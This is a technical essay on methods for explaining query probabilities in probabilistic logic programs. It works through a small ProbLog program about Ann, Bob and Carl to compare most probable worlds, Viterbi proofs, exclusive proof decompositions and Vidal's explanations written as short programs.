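# Explaining the conclusions of probabilistic logic programs: methods, and what makes an explanation faithful

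## Probabilistic logic programs and what their users ask to have explained

Probabilistic logic programming is a family of languages and methods for reasoning with rules when some facts are uncertain. It grew out of logic programming, in which a programmer writes facts and if-then rules and the computer works out what follows. In the probabilistic version, some facts hold only with a stated probability. A user enters a statement, called the query, and the program returns the probability that it is true.

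The languages suit problems with many objects and many uncertain links between them. In *On the Implementation of the Probabilistic Logic Programming Language ProbLog*, Kimmig, Demoen and colleagues (2010) wanted to query a network of genes, proteins and other biological concepts with about a million nodes and six million edges, where the links were only probable. A typical query is whether a path connects two nodes. A biologist who gets back a single probability from a network of that size will likely want to know where it came from before planning an experiment around it.

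### Rules, facts and possible worlds

Vidal (2022), in *Explanations as Programs in Probabilistic Logic Programming*, uses a program about three people, Ann, Bob and Carl, that is small enough to work through by hand. Written out in full, it has four uncertain facts and two rules:

```
0.8::stress(ann).
0.8::stress(bob).
0.3::influences(bob,carl).
0.1::influences(ann,bob).

smokes(X) :- stress(X).
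smokes(X) :- influences(Y,X), smokes(Y).
```

The program is written in ProbLog, an extension of the logic programming language Prolog. Each of the first four lines is a *probabilistic fact*, a statement that is true with the probability given before the double colon, independently of the others. In the rules, ":-" means "if", the comma means "and", and a capital letter stands for any person. So X smokes if X is stressed, and X smokes if someone who smokes influences X. The program contains no fact about Carl being stressed.

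To see what the program means, imagine tossing one weighted coin for each probabilistic fact. The tosses settle which of the four facts hold, and the rules then settle everything else. Suppose Bob is stressed and influences Carl, while Ann is calm and has no influence on Bob. Bob smokes by the first rule, Carl smokes by the second, and Ann does not smoke, because no rule makes her a smoker. This complete setting of the facts, with all that the rules then imply, is a *possible world*. Since the facts are independent, its probability is a product: 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.0432. For any world $w$,

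$$P(w)=\prod_{f \text{ true in } w} p_f \;\cdot \prod_{f \text{ false in } w} (1-p_f)$$

where $p_f$ is the probability of the fact $f$. The *success probability* of a query $q$ is the total probability of the worlds in which $q$ is true:

$$P(q)=\sum_{w \,:\, q \text{ true in } w} P(w)$$

These two formulas are the core of the *distribution semantics*, the standard account of what a probabilistic logic program means. David Poole and Taisuke Sato developed it from different starting points. In *Probabilistic Horn abduction and Bayesian networks* (1993), Poole attached probabilities to hypotheses that a reasoner may assume to account for an observation. He showed that the resulting language can express any discrete Bayesian network, the standard graphical model of how uncertain variables depend on one another.

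*A Statistical Learning Method for Logic Programs with Distribution Semantics* (Sato, 1995) gave the distribution semantics its general definition and its name. The definition starts from a probability distribution over the facts alone. Each setting of the facts has exactly one least model under the rules, the smallest set of statements that the facts and rules force to be true, so the distribution extends from the facts to every statement in the program. The definition covers infinitely many facts and does not require them to be independent. In the paper's first small example, one fact holds with probability 0.4 and another with 0.5, but both hold together with probability 0.1 rather than the 0.2 that independence would give. Independence later became the usual convention, and *Probabilistic Programming Concepts* (De Raedt and Kimmig, 2013) describes independent facts and independent choices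 as the two most popular forms of the semantics. Under this convention, a modeller who wants two things to depend on each other has to write rules that connect them.

### How likely Carl is to smoke

Four probabilistic facts make 16 possible worlds. Carl smokes in five of them, and in all five Bob influences Carl.

| stress(ann) | stress(bob) | influences(ann,bob) | influences(bob,carl) | Probability |
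|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | true | 0.1728 |
| false | true | false | true | 0.0432 |
| true | true | true | true | 0.0192 |
| false | true | true | true | 0.0048 |
| true | false | true | true | 0.0048 |

The total is 0.2448. Listing worlds is fine for four facts and hopeless for forty, which would make about a trillion of them.

It is quicker to work backwards from the query. Carl smokes if Carl is stressed, which no fact allows, or if a smoker influences Carl, and the only candidate is Bob. Bob smokes if Bob is stressed, or if Ann smokes and influences Bob. Ann smokes only if Ann is stressed. Substituting each condition into the one before it gives

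$$\text{influences(bob,carl)} \wedge \big(\text{stress(bob)} \vee (\text{influences(ann,bob)} \wedge \text{stress(ann)})\big)$$

This is the *lineage* of smokes(carl): the Boolean formula over probabilistic facts that is true in exactly the worlds where the query is true. Each fact occurs in it once, so one can compute the probability from the inside out. Ann is stressed and influences Bob with probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so this route to Bob fails with probability 0.92. Bob's own stress is absent with probability 0.2. Bob therefore escapes smoking with probability 0.2 × 0.92 = 0.184 and smokes with probability 0.816, and

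$$P(\text{smokes(carl)}) = 0.3 \times (1 - 0.2 \times 0.92) = 0.2448.$$

The lineage also contains the query's two *proofs*, the chains of rule applications that lead from the query back to facts. One proof uses Bob's stress and has probability 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. The other goes through Ann and has probability 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.024. Their sum, 0.264, is too high because both proofs hold in the world where all four facts are true, and the sum counts that world's probability of 0.0192 twice. Kimmig and colleagues point out that removing such double counting is in general #P-complete, which puts it among the hardest counting problems. To do it, their system first turns the formula into a compact diagram. Because of the double counting, a user who is shown the proofs with their probabilities cannot be expected to reach the answer by adding them up.

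### Exclusive outcomes, negation and evidence

An *annotated disjunction* is a rule with several exclusive outcomes, each with its own probability. Vidal (2024), in *Explaining Explanations in Probabilistic Logic Programming*, gives a medical example: if X is a contact of someone with covid, then X has covid with probability 0.4, flu with probability 0.3, and neither with probability 0.3. When two such rules share an outcome, many languages treat them as independent causes. De Raedt and Kimmig illustrate this with Russian roulette played with two guns, each fatal with probability 1/6, so that pulling both triggers is fatal with probability 1 − (5/6)², or about 0.31. One can always translate an annotated disjunction into probabilistic facts and ordinary rules without changing any success probability. In the covid example, a fact with probability 0.4 determines whether X has covid. If X does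 not, another fact with probability 0.5 determines whether X has flu, since 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. An explanation based on the translated program could therefore include the probability 0.5, which the program's author never wrote.

*Negation as failure* treats a statement as false when no proof of it exists. Fierens, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2013), in *Inference and Learning in Probabilistic Logic Programs using Weighted Boolean Formulas*, contrast this with classical logic. Given only the rule "a if b", classical logic allows three combinations of truth values, while a logic program allows only the one in which both are false, because nothing establishes b. In the same way, Carl is not stressed in any world of the smokers program, and "Carl does not smoke" has probability 0.7552 although no line of the program mentions not smoking. Statements that support only each other are also false,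 so if Ann and Bob influenced each other and neither were stressed, neither would smoke. Fierens and colleagues show that naively translating the rules into "if and only if" formulas wrongly admits a world in which two people smoke solely because of each other. Rules can also have negated conditions, which can leave statements undecided. For example, the pair "p if not q" and "q if not p" settles neither p nor q. *Well-Definedness and Efficient Inference for Probabilistic Logic Programming under the Distribution Semantics* (2011) follows the common policy of admitting only programs in which every world makes each statement either true or false, so that all the uncertainty comes from the probabilistic choices.

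*Evidence* consists of statements that someone has observed to be true or false. The probability of a query $q$ given evidence $e$ is the usual conditional probability,

$$P(q \mid e)=\frac{P(q \wedge e)}{P(e)}.$$

Suppose somebody sees Carl smoking. Only the five worlds in the table remain possible, and their probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. The probability that Bob influences Carl rises from 0.3 to 1, that Bob is stressed from 0.8 to 0.24/0.2448, or about 0.98, and that Ann influences Bob from 0.1 to about 0.12. The facts also stop being independent. If we then learned that Bob is not stressed, Ann's influence on Bob would become certain, because no other route to Carl would be left. Evidence also changes what "why does Carl smoke?" means. The question is about a prediction with probability 0.2448 until Carl is seen smoking, after which the user takes the smoking as given and wants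 to know what explains it.

These ideas carry over between the main languages. ProbLog, PRISM and the Independent Choice Logic (ICL), which extends Poole's 1993 system, are closely related to one another and to logic programs with annotated disjunctions (LPADs) and CP-logic, which build the exclusive outcomes into the rules. According to *The PITA System* (2011), ProbLog, PRISM, ICL and LPADs have the same expressive power, and the work of translating a program from one to another grows linearly. PRISM is less convenient for some programs because it requires the proofs of a query to exclude one another. The smokers program, whose two proofs can hold together, would need rewriting first.

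### Four questions behind "why"

A user who sees 0.2448 next to smokes(carl) and asks why may want any of several things.

Someone who knows that Carl leads an easy life might ask, *How can it be true that he smokes?* The answer is a route from the facts to the conclusion: Bob smokes because he is stressed, and Bob influences Carl. The route's probability hardly matters, since the route through Ann, with probability 0.024, also shows how Carl could come to smoke, though most people would presumably prefer the more likely one.

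A different user accepts that Carl might smoke but asks why his probability is so low when Bob smokes with probability 0.816. This question, *Why is it this probable?*, concerns all the worlds together. Every route to Carl passes through influences(bob,carl), so Carl's probability of smoking cannot exceed 0.3, even if everyone else is stressed. No single proof shows this limit, because one proof does not rule out another route that avoids Bob.

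Someone who asks *What caused it?* already accepts that Carl smokes and is asking about the actual world. Suppose all four facts are true in that world. If Bob had not been stressed, Ann's influence would still have made Bob smoke, and then Carl. It is therefore hard to say whether Bob's stress counts as a cause, and we can't settle this from the number 0.2448.

Another user wants Carl not to smoke and asks *what would change the probability that he does*. Eliminating Bob's stress lowers it to 0.024. Eliminating Ann's lowers it only to 0.24, although the two stress facts have the same probability in the program. Ending Bob's influence on Carl lowers it to zero.

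These questions are easy to confuse, and researchers sometimes confuse them. Vidal (2022) says a good explanation should have "causal structure", meaning the chain of inferences from the query back to the probabilistic facts. Such a chain explains how the query can be true. It explains what causes the query to be true only if the rules describe causal mechanisms. The distribution semantics does not require this, so a rule can infer a disease from a symptom as legitimately as a symptom from a disease.

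There is a further complication, which is that "explanation" has long been a technical term in this field. In the technical report that preceded Poole's article, also titled *Probabilistic Horn abduction and Bayesian networks*, explanations are arguments whose premises come from the possible hypotheses, and the probability of an explanation is the product of the probabilities of its hypotheses. Later definitions mostly keep the premises and leave the argument out. For Kimmig and colleagues an explanation is a minimal set of probabilistic facts that, together with the rules, entails the query. Carl's smoking has two:

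- influences(bob,carl) and stress(bob)
- influences(bob,carl), influences(ann,bob) and stress(ann)

*Lazy Explanation-Based Approximation for Probabilistic Logic Programming* (2015) defines an explanation as a partial setting of the facts that picks out a set of worlds where the query is true. In *Integrating Belief Domains into Probabilistic Logic Programs*, Azzolini, Riguzzi and Swift (2025) likewise accept any consistent set of choices that makes the query true in every world compatible with it. They do not require the set to be minimal, so the shorter set above is still an explanation if "Ann is not stressed" is added, and each full row of the table is one too. Vidal notes in the 2024 paper that elsewhere "explanation" often means a complete world.

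These definitions were meant for computing probabilities, and they do that well. The success probability can be computed by collecting enough such sets to cover every world where the query is true, then correcting for overlaps. The sets are much less useful to someone who wants to know the reason for an answer. Vidal (2024) says bluntly that such a set "does not explain why the query is true". The set containing influences(bob,carl) and stress(bob) omits both rules, so the reader has to reconstruct how Bob's stress affects Carl, which is trivial with two rules but may be very hard with two hundred. The set's probability, 0.24, is not the probability of the answer. If both proofs hold, the set doesn't help the reader choose between causes, and it doesn't show what the probability would be if Bob were no longer stressed.

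Researchers have proposed five competing kinds of explanation. The *most probable explanation* (MPE) is the most likely world consistent with the evidence. When the evidence is that Carl smokes, that world has probability 0.1728. A *sufficient set of choices* fixes the truth values of some facts so that the query is true whatever the values of the rest. A chain of inference also shows the rules, tracing the query back to the facts step by step. A causal account depends on what would have happened under different circumstances, so it needs a causal reading of the rules, such as the one that *How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge* (2026) extends to ProbLog. A measure of contribution assigns each fact or observation a number for its share in the probability.

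## Explanation as a list of random choices: the most probable world and the most probable proof

The simplest way to explain an answer is to list random choices. A possible world lists all of them, while a sufficient set lists just enough to make the query true. There are usually many candidates of either kind, and the standard method is to pick the most probable.

### The most probable world

Researchers first used this idea in Bayesian networks. As *Defining Explanation in Probabilistic Systems* (2013) recounts, most of them judged explanations by probability: the best one was whichever state of the world the evidence made likeliest. An explanation is then an informed guess about which world we are in. For Judea Pearl, from whom the term MPE comes, the guess had to be complete. In a probabilistic logic program with evidence $e$, the MPE is

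$$\mathrm{MPE}(e)=\arg\max_{w \,:\, e \text{ true in } w} P(w).$$

Conditioning on the evidence would divide every candidate's probability by the same number, $P(e)$, so it makes no difference to which world wins.

Given that Carl smokes, the MPE is the world in which Ann and Bob are both stressed, Bob influences Carl, and Ann does not influence Bob. This world has probability 0.1728. Dividing by 0.2448, the probability that Carl smokes, gives 0.71, the world's probability given that he smokes. Software usually prints the undivided number, here 0.1728, which can look small.

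The MPE's main attraction is that it is one coherent scenario. Suppose a machine has stopped, and any of three independent faults, with probabilities 0.12, 0.11 and 0.10, would have stopped it. Given the stoppage, the faults have probabilities of about 0.41, 0.37 and 0.34. Each is below one half, so someone who judged the faults separately would conclude that none had occurred, which contradicts the evidence. The MPE contains only the most likely fault. It can never contradict the evidence, because it is chosen from the worlds that fit the evidence.

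The MPE is also optimal in that no other complete account of what happened is more probable. Anyone who prefers a different account can check this by multiplying the probabilities of its facts and comparing the result with the MPE's probability. The same definition covers several observations at once, including observations that something is false.

Often a user cares about only some of the facts. *Maximum a posteriori* (MAP) inference finds the most probable joint setting of a chosen group of facts $X$, adding up the probabilities of all the worlds that agree on that setting:

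$$\mathrm{MAP}(X \mid e)=\arg\max_{x} P(X=x \mid e).$$

The MPE is the special case in which $X$ contains every fact. It would be natural to expect the answers for a small group and for a large one to agree wherever the groups overlap, but they need not. Bellodi, Alberti and colleagues (2020), in *MAP Inference for Probabilistic Logic Programming*, show this with a medical test. A patient has a disease with probability 0.05, and the equipment malfunctions with probability 0.05. A malfunction always produces a positive result, and the disease produces one with probability 0.999. With neither, the result is positive with probability 0.0001. The test comes back positive. Multiplying out the possibilities gives the following:

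| Choices to settle | Most probable setting | Its probability | Main rival | Its probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease only | Disease | 0.049953 | No disease | 0.047590 |
| Disease and malfunction | Malfunction, no disease | 0.047500 | Disease, no malfunction | 0.047453 |
| All four random choices | Disease, no malfunction | 0.047448 | Malfunction, no disease | 0.047448 |

If a doctor asks only whether the patient is ill, the most probable answer is yes, but if the doctor asks about the disease and the equipment together, the most probable answer is that the equipment failed and the patient is well. Both answers are correct. The total probability of illness includes the cases where the equipment also failed, whereas the second answer is the single most probable combination of disease and equipment states.

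The bottom row is odder, because Bellodi and colleagues report the world with the disease as the MPE even though the world with the malfunction has exactly the same probability. A possible world includes an outcome for every random choice, even whether the test would have detected a disease that the patient does not have. That irrelevant choice multiplies the probability of the malfunction world by 0.999, which cancels its small lead. The software presumably found the disease world first and kept it.

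### How systems find the most probable world

PITA, the reasoner that Bellodi and colleagues extended, works on a *binary decision diagram*. This is a graph that tests one fact after another until the truth of the query is settled. To get a success probability, one works from the bottom up. At a node for a fact with probability $p$, the value is $p\,v_1+(1-p)\,v_0$, where $v_1$ and $v_0$ are the values of the branches on which the fact is true and false. To get the MPE, one replaces the sum with the larger of its two terms:

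$$\max\big(p\,v_1,\;(1-p)\,v_0\big).$$

In the smokers program, suppose Bob influences Carl. If Bob is stressed, Carl smokes regardless of Ann, so we can choose the more probable value for each fact about Ann, which is that she is stressed and that she does not influence Bob. This gives 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If Bob is not stressed, Ann must be stressed and influence Bob for Carl to smoke, which gives 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. The value at the node for Bob's stress is the larger of 0.8 × 0.72 = 0.576 and 0.2 × 0.08 = 0.016. Multiplying 0.576 by 0.3, the probability that Bob influences Carl, gives 0.1728.

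MAP needs both operations, a maximum over the chosen facts and a sum over the others. Their order matters because a maximum of sums is generally different from a sum of maxima, so PITA rearranges the diagram to put the chosen facts first. ProbLog's documentation describes separate "mpe" and "map" modes. The "mpe" mode uses a solver that searches for the best-scoring way to satisfy a logical formula, while the "map" mode reuses a method for choosing the decision with the highest expected utility.

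Translating a rule with several exclusive outcomes into ordinary probabilistic facts preserves success probabilities but can change the MPE. In the covid example, covid, flu and neither had probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the translation used a fact with probability 0.4 for covid and one with probability 0.5 for flu. The flu fact can be true or false even when the covid fact is true, so covid is split between two worlds of probability 0.2 each, while flu and neither keep one world each at 0.3. The most probable outcome therefore corresponds to the least probable worlds. Bellodi and colleagues avoid this error by giving each outcome its own variable and adding a constraint that exactly one of them is true.

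Their experiments compared PITA with ProbLog 2.1 on four artificial sets of programs, with a limit of 24 hours per run. Neither system was faster on all four. On a family of rules with growing numbers of negated conditions, where MAP had to settle half the choices, PITA took 0.8 seconds and ProbLog about eight and a half hours. On programs about the inheritance of blood types, with 20% of the choices to settle, ProbLog took 9 seconds and PITA about an hour. For random networks of 100 nodes or more, only PITA returned MAP answers. For the MPE on the same kind of network, PITA was slower than ProbLog on larger networks.

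These timings are now mostly out of date. *Most Probable Explanation in Probabilistic Answer Set Programming* (2025) tested several systems on 588 programs about whether a path connects two nodes, in networks of up to 100 nodes. An encoding for a general-purpose logic solver and the existing system plingo, which uses the same solver, each solved even the largest case in about a second. Path-finding is only one kind of problem, and the encoding rounds the logarithms of the probabilities, so it could misrank worlds with nearly equal probabilities. Still, if the MPE is a poor explanation of an ordinary program, computation time is unlikely to be the reason.

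The same paper extends the MPE to *answer set programming*, in which the rules may leave several outcomes open even after every probabilistic fact has a value. Each outcome is an *answer set*. "The most probable world in which the evidence is true" then has two readings, because the evidence may hold in every answer set of a world or only in some. The paper's example is a map-colouring puzzle with four nodes and three colours, where linked nodes must differ. Node 1 is red, node 4 is green, and the evidence is that node 2 or node 3 is blue. The links are uncertain:

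- 1–2 with probability 0.6
- 1–3 with probability 0.1
- 2–4 with probability 0.2
- 3–4 with probability 0.7

The most probable world that allows a blue node contains the links 1–2 and 3–4 and has probability 0.3024. No node has to be blue in that world, because node 2 could be green and node 3 red. The most probable world that forces a blue node also contains the link 2–4, so node 2 must be blue, and it has probability 0.0756. Someone who wants to know why a node had to be blue needs this second world, even though it is less probable.

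Finding a world that forces the evidence is much harder. On programs about smoking among friends, with random probabilities, the paper's best method for this task solved cases with up to 18 people within the one-hour limit, while two other systems reached only 7 and 5. When every probability was 0.4, the same method solved cases with up to 69 people.

### Facts that play no part

In the MPE for Carl's smoking, Ann is stressed. Ann does not influence Bob in that world, so her stress has nothing to do with Carl's smoking. It appears in the MPE because a world includes an outcome for every random choice, and Ann is more likely to be stressed (0.8) than not (0.2). Learning that Carl smokes raises the probability that Ann is stressed only from 0.8 to 0.804. A reader who takes the MPE as a list of reasons will count Ann's stress among them.

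The same thing happens outside the smokers program, in the network that ProbLog's documentation uses to demonstrate the "mpe" mode. The evidence is that paths lead from node 1 to nodes 5 and 6. The resulting world contains the links 1→2, 2→5 and 2→6, which form these paths. It also contains 4→5 because that link's probability is 0.8, even though no path leads to node 4 in that world.

*Abduction with Probabilistic Logic Programming under the Distribution Semantics* (Azzolini, Bellodi and colleagues, 2021) gives a stranger example, a model of the volcanic island of Stromboli. An eruption requires a sudden release of energy and a rupture along one of two geological faults, and each ruptured fault then causes an eruption with probability 0.6. In the MPE for an eruption, the southwest–northeast fault ruptures and the east–west fault does not. The MPE still includes the outcome "eruption" for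 the east–west fault, meaning that this fault would have caused an eruption if it had ruptured.

Some facts can be left out of the explanation. According to *Most Probable Explanation in Probabilistic Answer Set Programming*, ProbLog and the software suite cplint, which includes PITA, already ignore facts that don't affect the probability of the evidence in any world. Their result is then not strictly the MPE, but it can be completed by giving each missing fact its more probable value. Leaving out such facts would remove a stranger called Dora who influences nobody, but not Ann's stress, which matters in a world where Ann influences Bob and Bob is calm.

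Without trimming, the probability of the MPE also depends on how much else the program describes. Adding twenty such strangers, each stressed with probability 0.8, lowers the MPE's probability from 0.1728 to about 0.002, even though nothing about Carl has changed. The probability is useful for comparing worlds of one program, but I would not use it to judge how good the explanation is.

### The most probable proof

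A sufficient set of choices leaves open the facts that don't matter. If Bob is stressed and influences Carl, then Carl smokes, whatever is true of Ann. This set is also minimal, because neither fact alone guarantees that Carl smokes. Such a set is considerably more useful than the MPE to readers who want the reasons for a conclusion rather than a full account of what happened.

The most probable sufficient set goes by the name of *Viterbi proof*, after an algorithm that finds the likeliest hidden sequence of states behind a series of observations. For a query $q$ it is

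$$\mathrm{VIT}(q)=\arg\max_{E}\;\prod_{f \text{ true in } E} p_f \prod_{f \text{ false in } E}(1-p_f),$$

where $E$ ranges over the sufficient sets for $q$. There is no need to demand minimality separately. Each further choice multiplies the probability by a number no greater than 1, so an idle fact can only lower the score, unless it was certain anyway.

Carl's Viterbi proof consists of Bob's influence and Bob's stress, with probability 0.24. This is higher than the MPE's 0.1728 because the proof covers four worlds, while the MPE is a single world. The names for the two overlap, so users should check which one a system has computed. For example, the "viterbi" command in cplint returns a proof, but Bragaglia and Riguzzi's documentation in *viterbi.pl* calls the result the "most probable explanation" of the query.

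In the smokers program the MPE simply adds details about Ann to the Viterbi proof. One might hope that this always happens, so that the proof would give the reason and the world would fill in the background. A game with four coloured lights shows that it doesn't:

```
0.4::red.
0.9::green.
0.5::blue.
0.6::yellow.

win :- red, green.
win :- blue, yellow.
```

The player wins if red and green both light up, or if blue and yellow both do. Red and green have probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, and blue and yellow 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, so the Viterbi proof is red and green. Seven worlds contain a win:

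| red | green | blue | yellow | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| false | true | true | true | 0.162 |
| true | true | true | true | 0.108 |
| true | true | false | true | 0.108 |
| true | true | true | false | 0.072 |
| true | true | false | false | 0.072 |
| false | false | true | true | 0.018 |
| true | false | true | true | 0.012 |

The MPE is the world in the top row, where red is off and the player wins through blue and yellow. It contradicts the best proof, which uses red and green. The probability of red and green is spread fairly evenly over four worlds. More than half the probability of blue and yellow is in a single world, because red is usually off and green is usually on.

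The top row is misleading for someone who wants to know why the player won. Red being off did nothing to bring about the win, and it is listed only because red is off more often than not. Given a win, red was on with probability 0.67, so a user who reads "red: false" in the most probable explanation and concludes that red was probably off is wrong. The MPE is the most probable row as a whole, and that row has a probability of only 0.29 given a win.

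The Viterbi proof has a different limitation. Given a win, red and green were both on with probability 0.65, and blue and yellow with probability 0.54. These add up to more than 1 because sometimes all four lights are on. The Viterbi proof therefore identifies the route that is most often available, but doesn't show that the player won by red and green instead of blue and yellow.

Both explanations can also change when the program describes things in finer detail, even if the detail makes no difference to winning. Suppose the modeller replaces the blue light with a light blue and a dark blue one, each with probability 0.25. At most one of them comes on, and either counts as blue. The chance of winning stays at 0.552, but the old MPE splits into two worlds of 0.081 each, and the new MPE, at 0.108, has red and green on and both blues off. If the modeller splits red in this way instead of blue,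 the best proof changes. Each shade of red together with green has probability 0.18, so the best proof becomes blue and yellow, at 0.30.

Azzolini and colleagues study *abduction*, which, unlike these two methods, looks for facts that would make the query more probable. The reasoner may assume certain facts that have no probability of their own, and it looks for the smallest set that maximises the probability of the query. On Stromboli, assuming a rupture along one fault gives an eruption with probability 0.42, and assuming both gives 0.588, so the answer is both. When the ruptures are instead random, with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4, the Viterbi proof includes only the southwest–northeast rupture and has probability 0.21. A second rupture would make an eruption more probable, but including it would lower the probability of the proof because it would also have to be true.

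### Proofs that overlap

One proof often covers only some of the worlds where the query is true, so an explanation may need to list several. A *covering set* is a collection of sufficient sets that together include every world in which the query is true. Carl's two proofs form a covering set. The proof from Bob's stress covers four of the five worlds where Carl smokes, and the proof through Ann covers two, including the one that the first misses. A covering set therefore explains the entire success probability, which neither the MPE nor the Viterbi proof can do.

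Adding the probabilities of overlapping proofs overestimates the probability of the conclusion. For Carl, it gave 0.264 instead of 0.2448. The error is larger in the game of lights, where 0.36 and 0.30 sum to 0.66 but the chance of winning is 0.552.

To make the sum come out right, one can count each world under only one proof. Put the sufficient sets in some order $E_1, E_2, \dots, E_n$, and let each claim only the worlds that no earlier set has claimed:

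$$P(q)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} P\big(E_i \wedge \neg E_1 \wedge \dots \wedge \neg E_{i-1}\big).$$

ProbLog has an "explain" mode that presents answers in this form. It prints a rewritten version of the program, a list of mutually exclusive proofs with their probabilities, and the success probability as their sum. For Carl, starting with Bob's stress, the exclusive proofs are:

- influences(bob,carl) and stress(bob), with probability 0.24
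- influences(bob,carl), influences(ann,bob), stress(ann) and *not* stress(bob), with probability 0.0048

Now 0.24 + 0.0048 = 0.2448, and the user can check the answer with a pocket calculator.

The drawback is the condition "Bob is not stressed", which appears in no rule of the program. Ann's influence makes Bob smoke whether or not he is stressed, and the condition only prevents the shared world from being counted twice. A reader cannot see this from the list and could reasonably conclude that Ann's influence works only when Bob is not stressed.

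The extra conditions also depend on the order. Starting with the proof through Ann gives three exclusive proofs:

- influences(bob,carl), influences(ann,bob) and stress(ann), with probability 0.024
- influences(bob,carl), stress(bob) and *not* influences(ann,bob), with probability 0.216
- influences(bob,carl), stress(bob), influences(ann,bob) and *not* stress(ann), with probability 0.0048

The total is again 0.2448, but the route through Ann now accounts for 0.024 of it, five times as much as before, and Bob's single proof has split in two. Both lists are correct decompositions, and the program gives no reason to prefer one over the other, so the individual figures do not measure the importance of each route.

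ProbLog's explain mode does not support evidence either. It can decompose the prediction that Carl smokes with probability 0.2448, but it cannot explain a prediction about Bob conditioned on the observation that Carl smokes.

### Keeping only the best proofs

In a large network, a query may have far more proofs than a person could read or a computer could handle, so a common shortcut is to keep only the $k$ most probable. With $k=1$ this leaves the Viterbi proof, whose probability Kimmig and colleagues call the explanation probability of the query. The query is true in every world that the retained proofs cover, so their combined probability, after correcting for overlap, is a lower bound on the query's probability. For Carl, the best proof alone gives 0.24, which is 98% of the true value. In the game of lights, it gives 0.36 out of 0.552. The gap can be much larger, and the lower bound alone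 doesn't show the reader how large it is.

*Lazy Explanation-Based Approximation for Probabilistic Logic Programming* notes that Renkens and colleagues built formulas for both lower and upper bounds on a query's probability from explanations in 2014. One simple way to get an upper bound is to collect sufficient sets for the query being *false*. If Bob does not influence Carl, which has probability 0.7, Carl does not smoke. Carl therefore smokes with probability at most 0.3, and together with the best proof this puts the answer between 0.24 and 0.30. Carl also does not smoke if Bob is not stressed and Ann does not influence Bob. The worlds where this happens but Bob does influence Carl have probability 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.054, and subtracting this lowers the upper bound to 0.246.

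ProbLog has a setting that stops the computation once the two bounds are within a user-chosen distance of each other. The bounds are also useful as explanations. The upper bound explains why Carl's probability of smoking is so low, which no list of proofs that he smokes can do.

The $k$ most probable proofs are not always the best $k$ to show. Suppose a query follows from a and b, from a and c, or from d alone, where a has probability 0.5, b and c have 0.9 each, and d has 0.4. The two most probable proofs, at 0.45 each, both rely on a and together cover only 0.495. Replacing one of them with d raises the coverage to 0.67 and shows a route that the top two omit. Ranking proofs by what each adds to those already on the list would avoid this problem, but the result would again depend on the starting point.

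### Queries with endless explanations

For some programs, no finite list of proofs is complete. ProbLog's *Rolling dice* tutorial describes dice rolled one after another until the first six. The program computes the probability of stopping at a given die, which for die $n$ is $\frac{1}{6}\left(\frac{5}{6}\right)^{n-1}$. The probability that a six eventually comes up is 1, but this conclusion has infinitely many proofs, one for each die at which the first six could come up. The most probable proof is a six at the first die, with probability 1/6.

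The program also records the face of every die, which makes the problem worse. Stopping at the third die has 25 sufficient sets, one for each combination of two earlier faces other than six, each with probability 1/216. Covering 95% of the probability that a six ever comes up means going as far as the 17th die, which takes about 190 billion sufficient sets. A person would describe them all as "some number of rolls that aren't sixes, then a six".

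A complete world here specifies the outcomes of infinitely many dice, each outcome with probability 1/6, so every world has probability zero and no single world is the most probable. Bellodi and colleagues exclude such programs by allowing only finitely many random choices.

One can, however, describe an infinite collection by a finite pattern. *Model Checking with Probabilistic Tabled Logic Programming* (2012) represents the explanations of a query by a grammar that generates them, and then converts the grammar into a diagram much like a binary decision diagram, except that some nodes stand for whole families of explanations still to be expanded. For the dice, such a grammar needs only two cases: an explanation is either a six, or a non-six followed by another explanation. If $x$ is the probability of ever seeing a six, the same two cases give

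$$x=\tfrac{1}{6}+\tfrac{5}{6}\,x,$$

and therefore $x=1$. This is a better explanation than any number of listed proofs. It is better because it has stopped being a list: the recursion in the grammar follows the recursion in the program's rules.

### What a list of choices leaves out

The missing rules matter in small programs as well. Keep the four probabilistic facts about Ann, Bob and Carl, and replace the two original rules with these:

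```
smokes(carl) :- influences(bob,carl), stress(bob).
smokes(carl) :- influences(bob,carl), influences(ann,bob), stress(ann).
```

Carl smokes in the same five worlds as before, with the same probability of 0.2448. The most probable setting of the facts is the same, and so are the Viterbi proof, the covering set and the exclusive proofs. But Carl smokes for a different reason. In the original program, Bob's stress makes Bob smoke, which leads Carl to smoke. In the new program, Bob never smokes, and his stress leads Carl to smoke directly.

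Someone who wants to stop Carl from smoking would want to know which program describes the situation, since persuading Bob to quit can help only in the original one. They cannot learn this from a list of facts, however probable or minimal. Printing the whole world, with everything that follows from the facts, helps a little, because "Bob smokes" then appears for the original program and not for the other. But it is only one true statement among several, alongside Ann's smoking, from which nothing else follows in that world. To show that Carl's smoking depends on Bob's, an explanation has to include the rule that connects them, for instance by turning each proof into a short program of its own.

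## Explanation as a chain of inference: turning each proof into a short program

In the 2022 paper, Germán Vidal proposes explaining a query with a set of small programs, one for each proof. Each program contains the probabilistic facts that the proof uses and the rules that lead from them to the query, with names like Bob and Carl in place of the variables. For Carl's most probable proof, the explanation is:

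```
0.3::influences(bob,carl).
0.8::stress(bob).
smokes(bob) :- stress(bob).
smokes(carl) :- influences(bob,carl), smokes(bob).
query(smokes(carl)).
```

The last line tells ProbLog which probability to compute. The explanation is itself a working program, and running it returns 0.24.

### Why not a world, the whole program or a proof tree

Vidal's main objection to possible worlds and to minimal sets of facts as explanations is that neither shows the chain of inference.

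One could also show the user the original program. Its rules are fairly easy to read and translate into English, but they describe the whole model rather than the particular answer. This hardly matters with two rules and three people, but with a thousand people the reader would have to find the few facts that bear on Carl and work out which person each variable stands for at each step.

A proof tree shows the steps. Vidal uses the term for an *SLD tree*, the record of Prolog's search for proofs, which branches wherever more than one rule or fact matches. Carl's tree has four branches. Two succeed, one through Bob's stress and one through Ann's. The other two fail, because nothing in the program could make Carl stressed and nobody influences Ann. Vidal objects that such trees are usually very large and too complex for non-experts. Kimmig and colleagues note that a network with a few dozen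 links can easily have around a million paths between two nodes, and each path is a separate proof.

Vidal therefore takes one successful branch at a time and writes it as facts and rules. Showing one proof at a time clearly makes an explanation smaller. That non-experts find rules easier to read than trees is an assumption, which the paper does not test on readers. In the 2024 paper, Vidal went back to trees, although still with one proof in each. Drawn as an indented outline, Carl's first proof would look like this:

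```
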